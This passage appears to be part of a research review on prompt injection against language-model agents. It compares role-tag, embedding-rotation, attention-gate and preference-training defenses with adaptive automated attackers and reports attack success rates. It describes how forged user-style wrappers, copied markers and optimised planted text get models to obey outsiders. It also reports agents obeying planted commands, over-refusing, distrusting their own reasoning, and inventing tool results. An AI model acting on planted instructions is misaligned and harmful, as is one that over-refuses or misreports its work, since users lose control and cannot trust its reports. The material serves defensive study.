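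A supporter of the judgment view could object that a wrapper naming the user may change how the model perceives the command, but also makes a false claim of authority. A model with poor judgment might accept that claim even if it correctly identifies the command as web page text. Ye and colleagues partly answer this with a regression that holds the stated role constant. Userness still predicted success, and they estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Differences in spacing and format, which make no claim of authority, were enough to matter.

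The evidence for the forgeries is less clear. Their success rate rose from 9 percent at the lowest level of confusion to 90 percent at the highest, but the 626 attempts combined original forgeries with rewritten ones. Much of the rise could reflect the difference between these two groups, and a rewrite changes many things at once. In both tests, Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the internal signal change with it. Changing the signal without changing the text would be better evidence of causation. Zeng tried something related by adding a direction to Llama's internal states to try to strengthen the system's authority. In a few case studies, this made the model follow instructions more closely, regardless of who gave them.

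### Newer models and other probes

Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the 1,000 agent trials on just one of them. Newer models have replaced all four. The probes are also linear, so they look for a role along a single direction in the model's internal states and may miss information about the tag that lies elsewhere. Nikolaou and colleagues' result on invertibility implies that a tag practically always leaves some trace, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space". Their results show only that the model's main signal for a role follows style.

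*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026) replicated the earlier finding on two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, and added a second method. It first used role probes, with 1,000 conversations for each condition. The probes flagged nothing in clean tool output as coming from another source, but when the output contained an injection, they flagged some part of it every time. In the second test, the user quoted the passage and asked the model, "Did I send this to you?" Both models attributed every injected passage to a source other than the tool.

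The two methods gave different results, however, when the injection had an added prefix. When asked, Gemma never misattributed the passage and Qwen misattributed it 25 percent of the time, but the probes still flagged every case. So a model can correctly identify a passage's source even when a probe detects a different role inside the model. The probes in this experiment flag a passage if even one token crosses a threshold, so they are useful as warnings, but a flag is weak evidence that the model has misread the whole passage.

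*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) gives more support to the view that models register the source but fail to act on it. It trained probes to tell instructions from data when quotation marks were no longer a clue. In the hardest version, the quotation marks went with one role during training and with the other during the test, so a probe that relied on them would have failed. The best score was 0.924, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. This suggests that the model's internal states contained the information, whether or not the model used it. But quotation marks disguise the source much less than a convincing imitation of a user's voice does, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that style can override a tag.

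*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models and tested them as injection detectors. The scores lay between 0.63 and 0.82, better than guessing but far from reliable. The paper describes this part as exploratory, and it measured how much untrusted text inside user messages resembled system text, not how much tool output resembled a user. Together, the follow-ups support the claim that imitation distorts how models internally read roles, but they give less support to the claim that this distortion explains most successful attacks.

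### What each view can claim

Role tags are already a kind of channel. In Ye and colleagues' attack experiments, every tag was present and correct, but the models largely relied on something else. This counts against any version of the channel view on which a reliable label is enough. When Schneier (2026) recommended the research in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, a reader of his blog replied that the tags look like in-band signalling, the mistake that let callers whistle commands into the telephone network. Another reader suggested attaching to every token a mark that no outsider could write. Researchers have built designs of this general kind, and those are a fairer test of the channel view than tags alone.

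These results support the judgment view less than they might seem to. Its most distinctive prediction is that attacks will succeed even when every passage is correctly labeled, and these attacks did. But their success is informative only if the model can read the labels. Suppose an assistant mistakes a planted command to send out the user's files for the user's own words, and obeys it. It has misidentified the speaker but made no mistake about authority, since the user may well be entitled to send her own files wherever she likes. Teaching the assistant more about delegation would help only when even the user wouldn't have made the request.

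Supporters of the judgment view can answer that recognising a speaker also takes judgment. Research on source monitoring shows that people, too, infer sources from imperfect clues, and they learn which clues to trust. If a bank clerk accepts a confident manner in place of an identity card, we would say that she judged the evidence badly, not that she lacked a channel. On this account, the tag gives the model good evidence of who is speaking, but the model learned in training to rely on the style of the text, which is bad evidence.

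This reply fits the judgment view, whose definition includes poor judgment about evidence. It also brings the two views close together, because under both, the model should now give more weight to a mark that only the software can write. They still differ on how to achieve that. If the signal is too weak, as Wang and colleagues suspect, strengthening it inside the model should help without any training on attacks. If the model has instead learned bad habits, better training on ordinary tags should be enough.

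### Suspicion without recognition

A developer could also leave the confusion alone and train models to spot attacks, but Ye and colleagues argue that this makes models suspicious of genuine requests too. They say that a model can resist an injection only by perceiving that the text comes from a role without authority or by recognising the request as a familiar attack. A model that relies on memorised attacks has to treat every request of that type with suspicion. If it has learned that attackers often ask for file uploads, it will also hesitate when its user asks for one. Control then passes from the person in charge to the model's own judgment about what to allow.

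For example, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently by learning to distrust their own reasoning. They make remarks such as "this doesn't sound like my thinking", so they are still judging who wrote the text by its style. A model that second-guesses its genuine reasoning benefits less from it, and anyone monitoring the model can rely less on that reasoning to predict what it will do next.

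Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, accepted that models lack role perception but denied that supplying it would end the problem. He wrote that infallible recognition is out of reach and that we have never come close to it with people, which is why fraud flourishes. He would treat prompt injection like social engineering and rely on verification and other existing security measures. This is a good argument against anyone who promises a cure, but it doesn't show that better perception would be of little use. People make mistakes in recognising speakers, but they still do far better than someone who believes any text presented as coming from her employer.

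An agent can also resist an injected command by checking whether the command fits the user's task, without identifying who wrote it or memorising known attacks. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, for example, the agent can decline to upload her private files because uploading them has nothing to do with the summary. This check flags only requests that don't fit the task. If the user's instruction is broader, the agent loses this protection and again has to identify who is asking.

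## What happens when the source of text is marked inside the model

An ordinary role tag is a single token at the start of a passage that may run to thousands of tokens, and the models that Ye and colleagues probed relied more on how the passage sounded than on its tag. Defenders of the channel view can fairly object that this tests only a weak channel. Since 2024, several research groups have built stronger ones, in which software marks the source of text in a way that outsiders cannot forge. Some put better markers around the text and train the model to follow them. Others change the network so that every token carries information about its source.

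### Reserved markers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims to give language models something like the parameterised query. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program joins them with reserved tokens that mark where the instruction, the data and the reply begin. Before joining them, the program deletes any string in the data that would become one of those tokens. It repeats this until none remain, because deleting one such string can join two halves of another.

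A model has to be trained to use the markers. Chen and colleagues started from a public collection of training examples, most with an instruction, sometimes some data, and a good answer. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the data, if there was any. In half of these cases, they also added a fake reply and fake markers to make the first task look finished. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. Because the added instructions came from the same collection as the original ones, they couldn't be distinguished by their content, so the model had to rely on their position.

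The tests used two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and 208 exercises in which the data contained a planted instruction to print a set phrase. The strongest hand-written attack, which copied the real markers, succeeded 96 percent of the time against both undefended models but never against the defended ones. No other hand-written attack succeeded against the defended models more than 2 percent of the time. Usefulness hardly changed. With the defense, GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to those of an older model 67.6 percent of the time, up from 67.2, while Mistral's figure fell from 80.0 to 78.7.

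Automated attacks succeeded much more often. Planted text that another language model wrote and revised worked against 9 percent of the exercises with Llama and 36 percent with Mistral. An attack called GCG, which uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text make the desired reply more likely, succeeded 58 percent of the time with Llama and 56 percent with Mistral.

The StruQ experiments also show that most of the protection against hand-written attacks came from training rather than from the markers. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained Llama in the same way but used ordinary typed headings instead of reserved tokens, with no filter. The success rate of the best of six hand-written attacks still fell from 41 percent to zero. In another test, with the filter on, they tried five mixtures of typed and reserved markers, and each one held the success rate to 1 percent.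 The filter was still necessary because attacks that copied the real markers would have worked without it.

### Training on pairs of answers

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model can produce an astronomical number of different replies, so making one of them likelier does little to any other in particular. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the missing half. Each of their training examples has an input with a planted instruction, a good answer that does what the user asked, and a bad answer that obeys the planted text. The training then minimises

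loss = −log σ( β [ log π(good)/π₀(good) − log π(bad)/π₀(bad) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss therefore falls if the model becomes more likely to obey the user or less likely to obey the outsider.

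The strongest automated attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct without a defense, 27 percent with StruQ, and 1 percent with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 97, 45, and 8 percent. SecAlign resisted these attacks even though its training included only simple hand-written injections. It also didn't make either model's answers worse, while StruQ lowered Llama's score by about 4.5 points.

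The set-up gives reason to doubt that the channel produced this result. SecAlign used each model's existing format. Llama's format gave the data its own role tag, but Mistral's separated the instruction from the data with only a blank space, which any attacker can type. Mistral was still the more robust of the two. They are different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but Mistral's result shows that a model can get down to 1 percent on this test with practically no marker.

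Later work suggests that such a model may have learned instead to answer the first request and ignore later ones. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the version of SecAlign released for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. They gave it school mathematics problems with one worked example before the real question, all marked as trusted. The undefended model got 93.7 percent right and the SecAlign version 2.0 percent, often because it answered the example and ignored the question. In one conversation, it answered a question about Thai food and was then asked how to make chocolate chip cookies. It gave a recipe for Pad Thai, and returned to that recipe when the user changed the subject again.

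In SecAlign's training examples, the legitimate instruction always comes before the planted one. A model can do well on them by following whichever instruction comes first, a shortcut similar to the one Wang and colleagues found when they trained a model on roles. Such a model would resist injections in a short test without distinguishing text by its source.

### A label on every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that only a few tokens carry markers, so the signal may fade over a long document. Their design gives each role (system, user, data and the model's own output) a learned list of numbers and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. An outsider who writes text that ends up in the data cannot change which list is added. For example, if the embedding of a word is (2, 1) and the list for data is (0.5, −0.3), the word enters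 the network as (2.5, 0.7) whenever it occurs in data.

Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were trained on the same examples with and without labels marking the source of the text. With the labels, the share of attacks that the models resisted rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on a test of indirect injection, and by up to 18.68 points on a broader test that also included direct injection, attempts to extract the system text and harmful requests. Both figures are for the most favorable training set. Models trained with the labels followed ordinary instructions as well as those trained without them, or slightly better.

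Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added at the input also fades as the text passes through the network's layers, so they add one at every layer. Each layer has its own table of vectors, one for each privilege level, and adds the matching vector to a token's state before processing it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama with three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005 percent of the model.

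The experiment is unusually informative because it changed the marking but kept the training examples the same, so the examples can't explain differences in the results. It tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with reserved markers, with labels at the input, and with labels at every layer. Each version was trained once in the style of StruQ and once in the style of SecAlign. Attacks that used the model's weights succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often with labels at every layer than with the two older methods, with little loss of quality. The low end of that range is modest, since a 1.6-fold reduction would lower a success rate of 80 percent to 50.

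### ASIDE's quarter turn

ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, turns the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding something to them. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the word "send" had the embedding (1, 0). In an instruction, the word enters the network unchanged. In data, ASIDE first turns it by 90 degrees, using the rule

(x, y) → (−y, x)

so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, which ASIDE splits into pairs and turns pair by pair. The turn preserves the length of each vector and the angles between words, so "send" and "mail" are as similar to each other in data as they are in an instruction. It also adds nothing for the model to learn, because the rotation is fixed.

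The rotation guarantees that a word in data enters the network in a different form from the same word in an instruction, whatever the attacker writes. That form could still match a different word in an instruction. For example, "send" in data would look identical to an instruction word whose embedding was (0, 1). Such coincidences are very unlikely with thousands of dimensions, and a simple classifier could sort ASIDE's tokens into instructions and data perfectly from the first layer on.

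The rotation also doesn't guarantee that later layers use the difference. A layer could learn the reverse rule, (x, y) → (y, −x), which turns (0, 1) back into (1, 0) and erases the mark. Pant and colleagues exempt from their inseparability theorem a label that no layer can erase, so ASIDE fits the exemption less well than they suggest. Whether the network keeps the mark and acts on it depends on its further training.

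Zverev and colleagues kept attacks out of that training. They trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 harmless exercises, using markers alone, segment embeddings or ASIDE. Even the versions with markers alone had reserved tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than markers alone on separation, a measure that is higher when a model leaves requests in the data unanswered. Quality stayed about the same, except that Mistral dropped on one of two measures. The table gives the average success rate of indirect attacks, calculated from the results for each model.

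| Test | Markers alone | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, tasks with text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, tasks with code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ attacks at the end of the data | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ attacks at the beginning and end | 45% | 51% | 36% |

ASIDE therefore made models more robust without teaching them anything about attacks, as the channel view predicts, but many attacks still succeeded. The averages also combine very different results for individual models. Nearly all the improvement in the last row comes from Qwen3 8B, where the attack success rate fell from 45 to 8 percent, and Mistral, where it fell from 24 to 11 percent. In the other four models, the rate changed by no more than 5 percentage points, and in one of them it rose.

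To check that the rotation itself was responsible, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and removed the rotation from the planted instruction's embeddings, changing nothing else. The model obeyed the planted instruction almost twice as often. They also found that segment embeddings separated instructions from data perfectly at the input, but the advantage over ordinary models mostly disappeared in later layers, much as Kariyappa and Suh suspected.

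ASIDE did far worse when Shilov and colleagues fitted it to gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that reasons and uses tools. After light training on harmless exercises, the model obeyed 80.0 percent of the requests planted in data with the rotation off and 2.1 percent with it on. But the share of proper instructions it carried out fell from 95.4 to 62.5 percent, and the share of tasks it completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, fell from 64.2 to 8.4 percent.

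Retraining the whole model preserved more of its ability to follow instructions, but not its ability to use tools. In 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, it never obtained a result from a tool. For example, it said it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. When asked to summarise emails, it invented some of their contents. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against this model, but that is weak evidence of security because the model hardly acted. The adaptation was probably not careless, since three of ASIDE's designers also worked on this study, but Zverev and colleagues had claimed success only for single exchanges without tools.

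A strong mark need not have such large drawbacks. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) leaves the model frozen and annotates the text without using tokens. On the 9,160 tests behind the separation score, the model's rate of answering requests in the data fell from 73.6 to 2.8 percent, and its usefulness rose slightly, from 92.9 to 93.4 percent. However, these requests were fixed, mostly harmless, and not optimised to get past the overlay.

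### Turning down the attention

Shilov and colleagues' own design acts on attention, which a model computes in many parallel components called attention heads. Each head computes a weighted sum, and the design gives every head a multiplier, called a gate, for each kind of source. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, and its gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text. The weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give the user's request 91 percent of the attention and the planted command 9 percent.

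Researchers can also set the gates by hand, which allows a direct test of the channel view. Shilov and colleagues gave every head in gpt-oss-20b the same gate for tool output, without any training. The first column below is calculated from their settings, and the last row shows gates that the model learned separately for each head.

| Weight of tool output relative to trusted text | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
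|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

In the second row, a model with unchanged weights and no training against attacks fell for fewer than half as many attacks and completed more of its tasks. This is the clearest support for the channel view in these experiments. At the strongest setting, the model is safe mainly because it barely reads its tool output, which also prevents it from completing its tasks.

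Learning the gates separately for each head avoids most of that trade-off. Shilov and colleagues trained on SecAlign's pairs of good and bad answers but adjusted only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b, whereas SecAlign adjusts 38 million. The gated model couldn't learn SecAlign's shortcut as easily. With one worked example before each mathematics problem, the gated Llama 3.3 70B got 93.2 percent right.

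Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but some learned to attend more. When the researchers switched on only the gates that increase attention, gpt-oss-20b pointed out 28.2 percent of the planted instructions in a set of emails, compared with 11.0 percent for the ordinary model and 3.1 percent with all the gates on. All versions obeyed fewer than 1 percent of these instructions, so the difference is in how often the user learns about them. An assistant that uses all the gates may safely ignore an outsider who impersonates a colleague, but it will rarely warn the user.

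### Attackers who adapt

Fixed lists of attacks can make almost any model look safe. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents, the standard attacks never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b with a medium amount of reasoning, even without a defense. Shilov and colleagues then used RL-Hammer, which trains another language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever the target obeys. The attacking model needs only the target's responses, not its weights. On new cases, the best attackers succeeded 97 percent of the time against the undefended model, 85 percent against SecAlign and 10 percent against the learned gates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99, 82 and 1 percent. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, succeeded 36 percent of the time.

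The figures for the gates are low partly because the attack was weak. An attacking model learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b had few to learn from, since only 3.2 percent of its training attempts succeeded. The attacker that did best against the gates had trained against SecAlign. The result also depends on how much the target reasons. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned less, the best attacker succeeded 36 percent of the time against the gates and 82 percent of the time against SecAlign.

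An attacker with the model's weights can do more. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol refine an existing attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. The refined attack needed roughly three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases as it did against the undefended model. That is a real obstacle, but it would not stop a determined attacker for long. SecAlign made almost no difference to the computation required. Its earlier scores of 1 and 8 percent had also come from attacks that used the weights, so they reflected the weakness of those attacks more than the strength of the defense. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) had already reported breaking both StruQ and SecAlign with attacks designed around the models' architecture.

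*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) claims that marking sources in the architecture removes this danger. In its design, the application gives every token an origin label. The paper reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct withstood two attacks that used its weights, and explains this by noting that optimising the planted text can't change its label. But an attacker only needs text that makes the later layers act on it despite the label, and the refined attack on the gates found such text while every token kept its correct source. The attacks on the origin labels also looked for one text that would work across many cases, whereas the attack on the gates adapted its text to each case.

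How well ASIDE would resist trained attackers is still unclear. Shilov and colleagues state that their gates resist adaptive attacks better than ASIDE does, but their tables for the trained attackers don't include ASIDE. Even a low success rate would be hard to interpret, because the test counts an attack as successful only if the model calls a tool.

### The mark or the training

Several of these comparisons change the marking but keep the training the same: Wu and colleagues' models with and without segment embeddings, Kariyappa and Suh's three ways of labelling, and ASIDE with and without its rotation. The untrained gates involve no training at all. In most of these comparisons, a stronger mark led to fewer successful attacks. The main exception is segment embeddings, which helped in Wu and colleagues' experiments but did little or nothing in Zverev and colleagues'. The two groups used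 different models and exercises, and Zverev and colleagues compared models with the embeddings to an ordinary model that already had markers and an explanation of them.

SecAlign marks the source of text the same way StruQ does and changes only how the models are trained, and it cut the success of the strongest attacks by a factor of 27 in Mistral and nearly 6 in Llama. That is at least as large as the effect of moving the labels into every layer. But SecAlign's advantage mostly vanished under still stronger attacks, as the channel view predicts for defenses that rely on training. The learned gates lost much less, though we can't credit the marking alone, because they differ from SecAlign both in how the model receives information about the source and in how much of the model training can alter. The second difference may have kept the model from learning a shortcut.

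As the channel view predicts, marking the source of text inside a model makes planted commands less effective, even when nobody has taught the model about attacks. But the effect is weaker than the view predicts, and it gives no guarantee like that of a parameterised query. In all these designs, trusted and untrusted text still pass through the same layers and influence the same output. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future models might block attention between instructions and data in their first layers, which would come closer to separate pathways. The untrained gates show that taking this idea too far quickly makes a model useless.

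Even a perfect mark would also not settle what the model should do with the marked text. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their gates don't determine which sources deserve trust or what the user has authorised, and that some tasks, such as installing a software package, require following outside instructions. On AgentDyn, whose tasks include such helpful instructions, Llama 3.3 70B completed 33.7 percent of tasks when it wasn't under attack. The gates cut that to 18.3 percent, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7 percent. The gated gpt-oss-20b showed no such loss under attack, so the loss isn't inevitable. But an agent that has learned to ignore everything in its tool output will sometimes ignore directions it needs to finish the task.

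## What happens when models are trained to judge whom to obey

A model must still decide what to do with marked text, and developers try to teach that decision through training. They show the model many conflicts between a party with authority and one without it, and reward the model for siding with the first. If the judgment view is right, this training should work, even against attacks that were not in the training data, and more capable models should be harder to fool.

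### A ranking taught by example

The first attempt started from the channel view's diagnosis. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared a language model to an operating system in which every instruction runs in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Real operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. Wallace and colleagues tried to do the same for language models without changing the architecture, by training a model to defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict.

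According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first defense of this kind used GPT-3.5 and had three levels of authority. The model learned to follow a lower-ranked request if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore it if it conflicted. Requests for an unrelated task counted as conflicts. If a developer's system text sets up a cooking assistant, for example, the model should grant a user's request for metric units but ignore a request for help with a tax return. Tags tell the model how each instruction ranks, but it still has to infer what the developer intended to decide whether a request is compatible.

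Models also pick up the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that this data now consists largely of conversations with role tags, in which the assistant nearly always obeys the system text. The paper also warns that a model that has learned to trust system text will give extra weight to anything wrongly placed under a system tag, so better training makes a labelling mistake more harmful.

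Later work refined the ranking and the examples. The gravity-weighted method has five levels and penalizes violations near the top more heavily, such as letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces its examples with ordinary software. For instance, if the system text asked for a passage in capitals and the user asked for it in lower case, two short programs could write both answers, and the training would favor the one in capitals. This avoids grading errors because the answers don't need to be graded.

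OpenAI's version is *IH-Challenge*, a set of training tasks that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) released to other researchers. They list three reasons why the hierarchy is hard to teach. A model may fail a test because it couldn't follow the instruction, not because it obeyed the wrong party. Some conflicts are subtle. And models can learn shortcuts, such as refusing too much. The tasks therefore have answers that a program can check, and the system generates new attacks during training.

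The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, so it failed about 63 percent less often. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, while the model became more helpful on general safety tests and lost little ability elsewhere. Some of the 16 tests differed from the training tasks and some used human attackers, so the improvement extended beyond the training tasks. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle attackers who adapt.

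### Whose instructions count

Training a model to judge whom to obey requires a rule that determines the right answer in each example. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* says the model should ignore an instruction in an email unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to that email. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should treat the instruction as information.

If the user asks only for a summary of her morning's email, the assistant mentions the refund request and files nothing under either rule. The rules differ when she has told it to process approved refunds. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant has to decide whether she delegated any authority to such emails, and it could reasonably conclude that she did. Under Anthropic's, the email never gains authority. It is only evidence that a refund may be due, and evidence can be false, which may make it more natural for the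 assistant to check whether the department head really approved, though neither rule gives it a way to find out. OpenAI's default is easier to apply and to test, because "ignore it" is a definite answer.

OpenAI also gives its deployed agents a more concrete rule, a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and ask the user, such as before certain purchases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, compares agents with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For Astra, the newer model, the rate fell only from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, and its rate of leaking data didn't improve. These tests measure whether agents stay within the authority they were given when nobody is attacking them. The results suggest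 that a written rule about when to ask can make up for much poor judgment, but that it helps less once judgment has improved.

### Training against an automated attacker

Human testers can write only so many attacks, so developers have begun to automate attack writing. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, after internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI trained the agent against its automated attacker, which tests each attack in a simulator, and ITPro reports that it also set up a "rapid response loop" to find and fix further flaws. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), the update combined the newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it, so we can't attribute the updated agent's detection of the planted resignation email to the training alone.

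In July 2026 OpenAI described a more powerful successor in *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. Once the defender learns to resist one trick, the attacker no longer earns reward for using it and has to look for another.

OpenAI scaled up this method for GPT-6 Astra. The model's rate of resisting indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. But that test also relies on GPT-Red, and an agent may learn to resist an opponent it has trained against without resisting others equally well.

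An experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology shows how much the attacker matters. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), they ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three new attacks, using 40 tasks they had chosen because the original model was weak on them.

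The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful of the new attacks worked on 19 of its 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. That difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the way an automated attacker finds one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and rewords it thousands of times. Both programs checked for variety, but only in wording, and RL-Hammer had passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

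The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves what the user requested. This is close to the approach implied by the judgment view, because the agent considers what the user delegated and doesn't have to recognise an attack. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

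Agents that learn to distrust suspicious text often abandon the user's task when they reject an attack, but the retrained Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 61.86 to 64.95 percent. PIPETTE combines more varied attacks with the question about the user's purpose, so we can't determine from its overall result how much each contributed.

OpenAI says it wants to teach Astra "judgment that generalizes to new situations", and one of its tests offers some evidence of whether it has. In the test, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board, apparently used by other agents, where posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior,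 so Sol's figure overstates how often it would happen in ordinary use. Astra's result may overstate its resistance, because OpenAI warns that the model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested.

### What a rate of one percent means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques succeeded against Anthropic's model 1 percent of the time, and describes this as a meaningful risk. Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

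1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks, like the one Willison rejected, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Independence means that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. We can test this assumption against published results for Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark of very strong attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public hacking contests. VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for two later models on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. In the fourth column below, we apply the formula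 to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because an average hides large differences between scenarios. A model might resist every attack in nine scenarios out of ten and fall for a tenth of the attacks in the remaining one. Its average would be 1 percent per attempt, just as before. But a hundred attempts in each scenario would succeed in only 10 percent of the scenarios, because the model resists every attack in the rest.

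This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who knows the weak scenario will target it, and a user whose work resembles it faces a much higher risk than the average. Independence can also fail in the other direction. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the automated attackers do, improves with every attempt, so the formula would underestimate the risk.

### Rates from the newest models

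Developers' reports differ in which attacks they use, how many attempts they allow and whether other software protects the model. That protection can affect the results more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 was used as a browser agent, 31.5 percent of attack attempts succeeded without outside safeguards and 0.5 percent succeeded with them. The model's system card reports these per-attempt rates and also a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

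| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic's report | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic's report | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's report | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's report | 15 | 8.5% |
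| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The two companies' reports give different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0 and 27.0 percent, although both tests used attacks from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks selected from contests in early 2026, and a different selection could easily produce this gap. So we can compare Astra with Sol within OpenAI's report, but we can't conclude from Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent that Astra is four times as vulnerable. Even the comparison with Sol is imperfect, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

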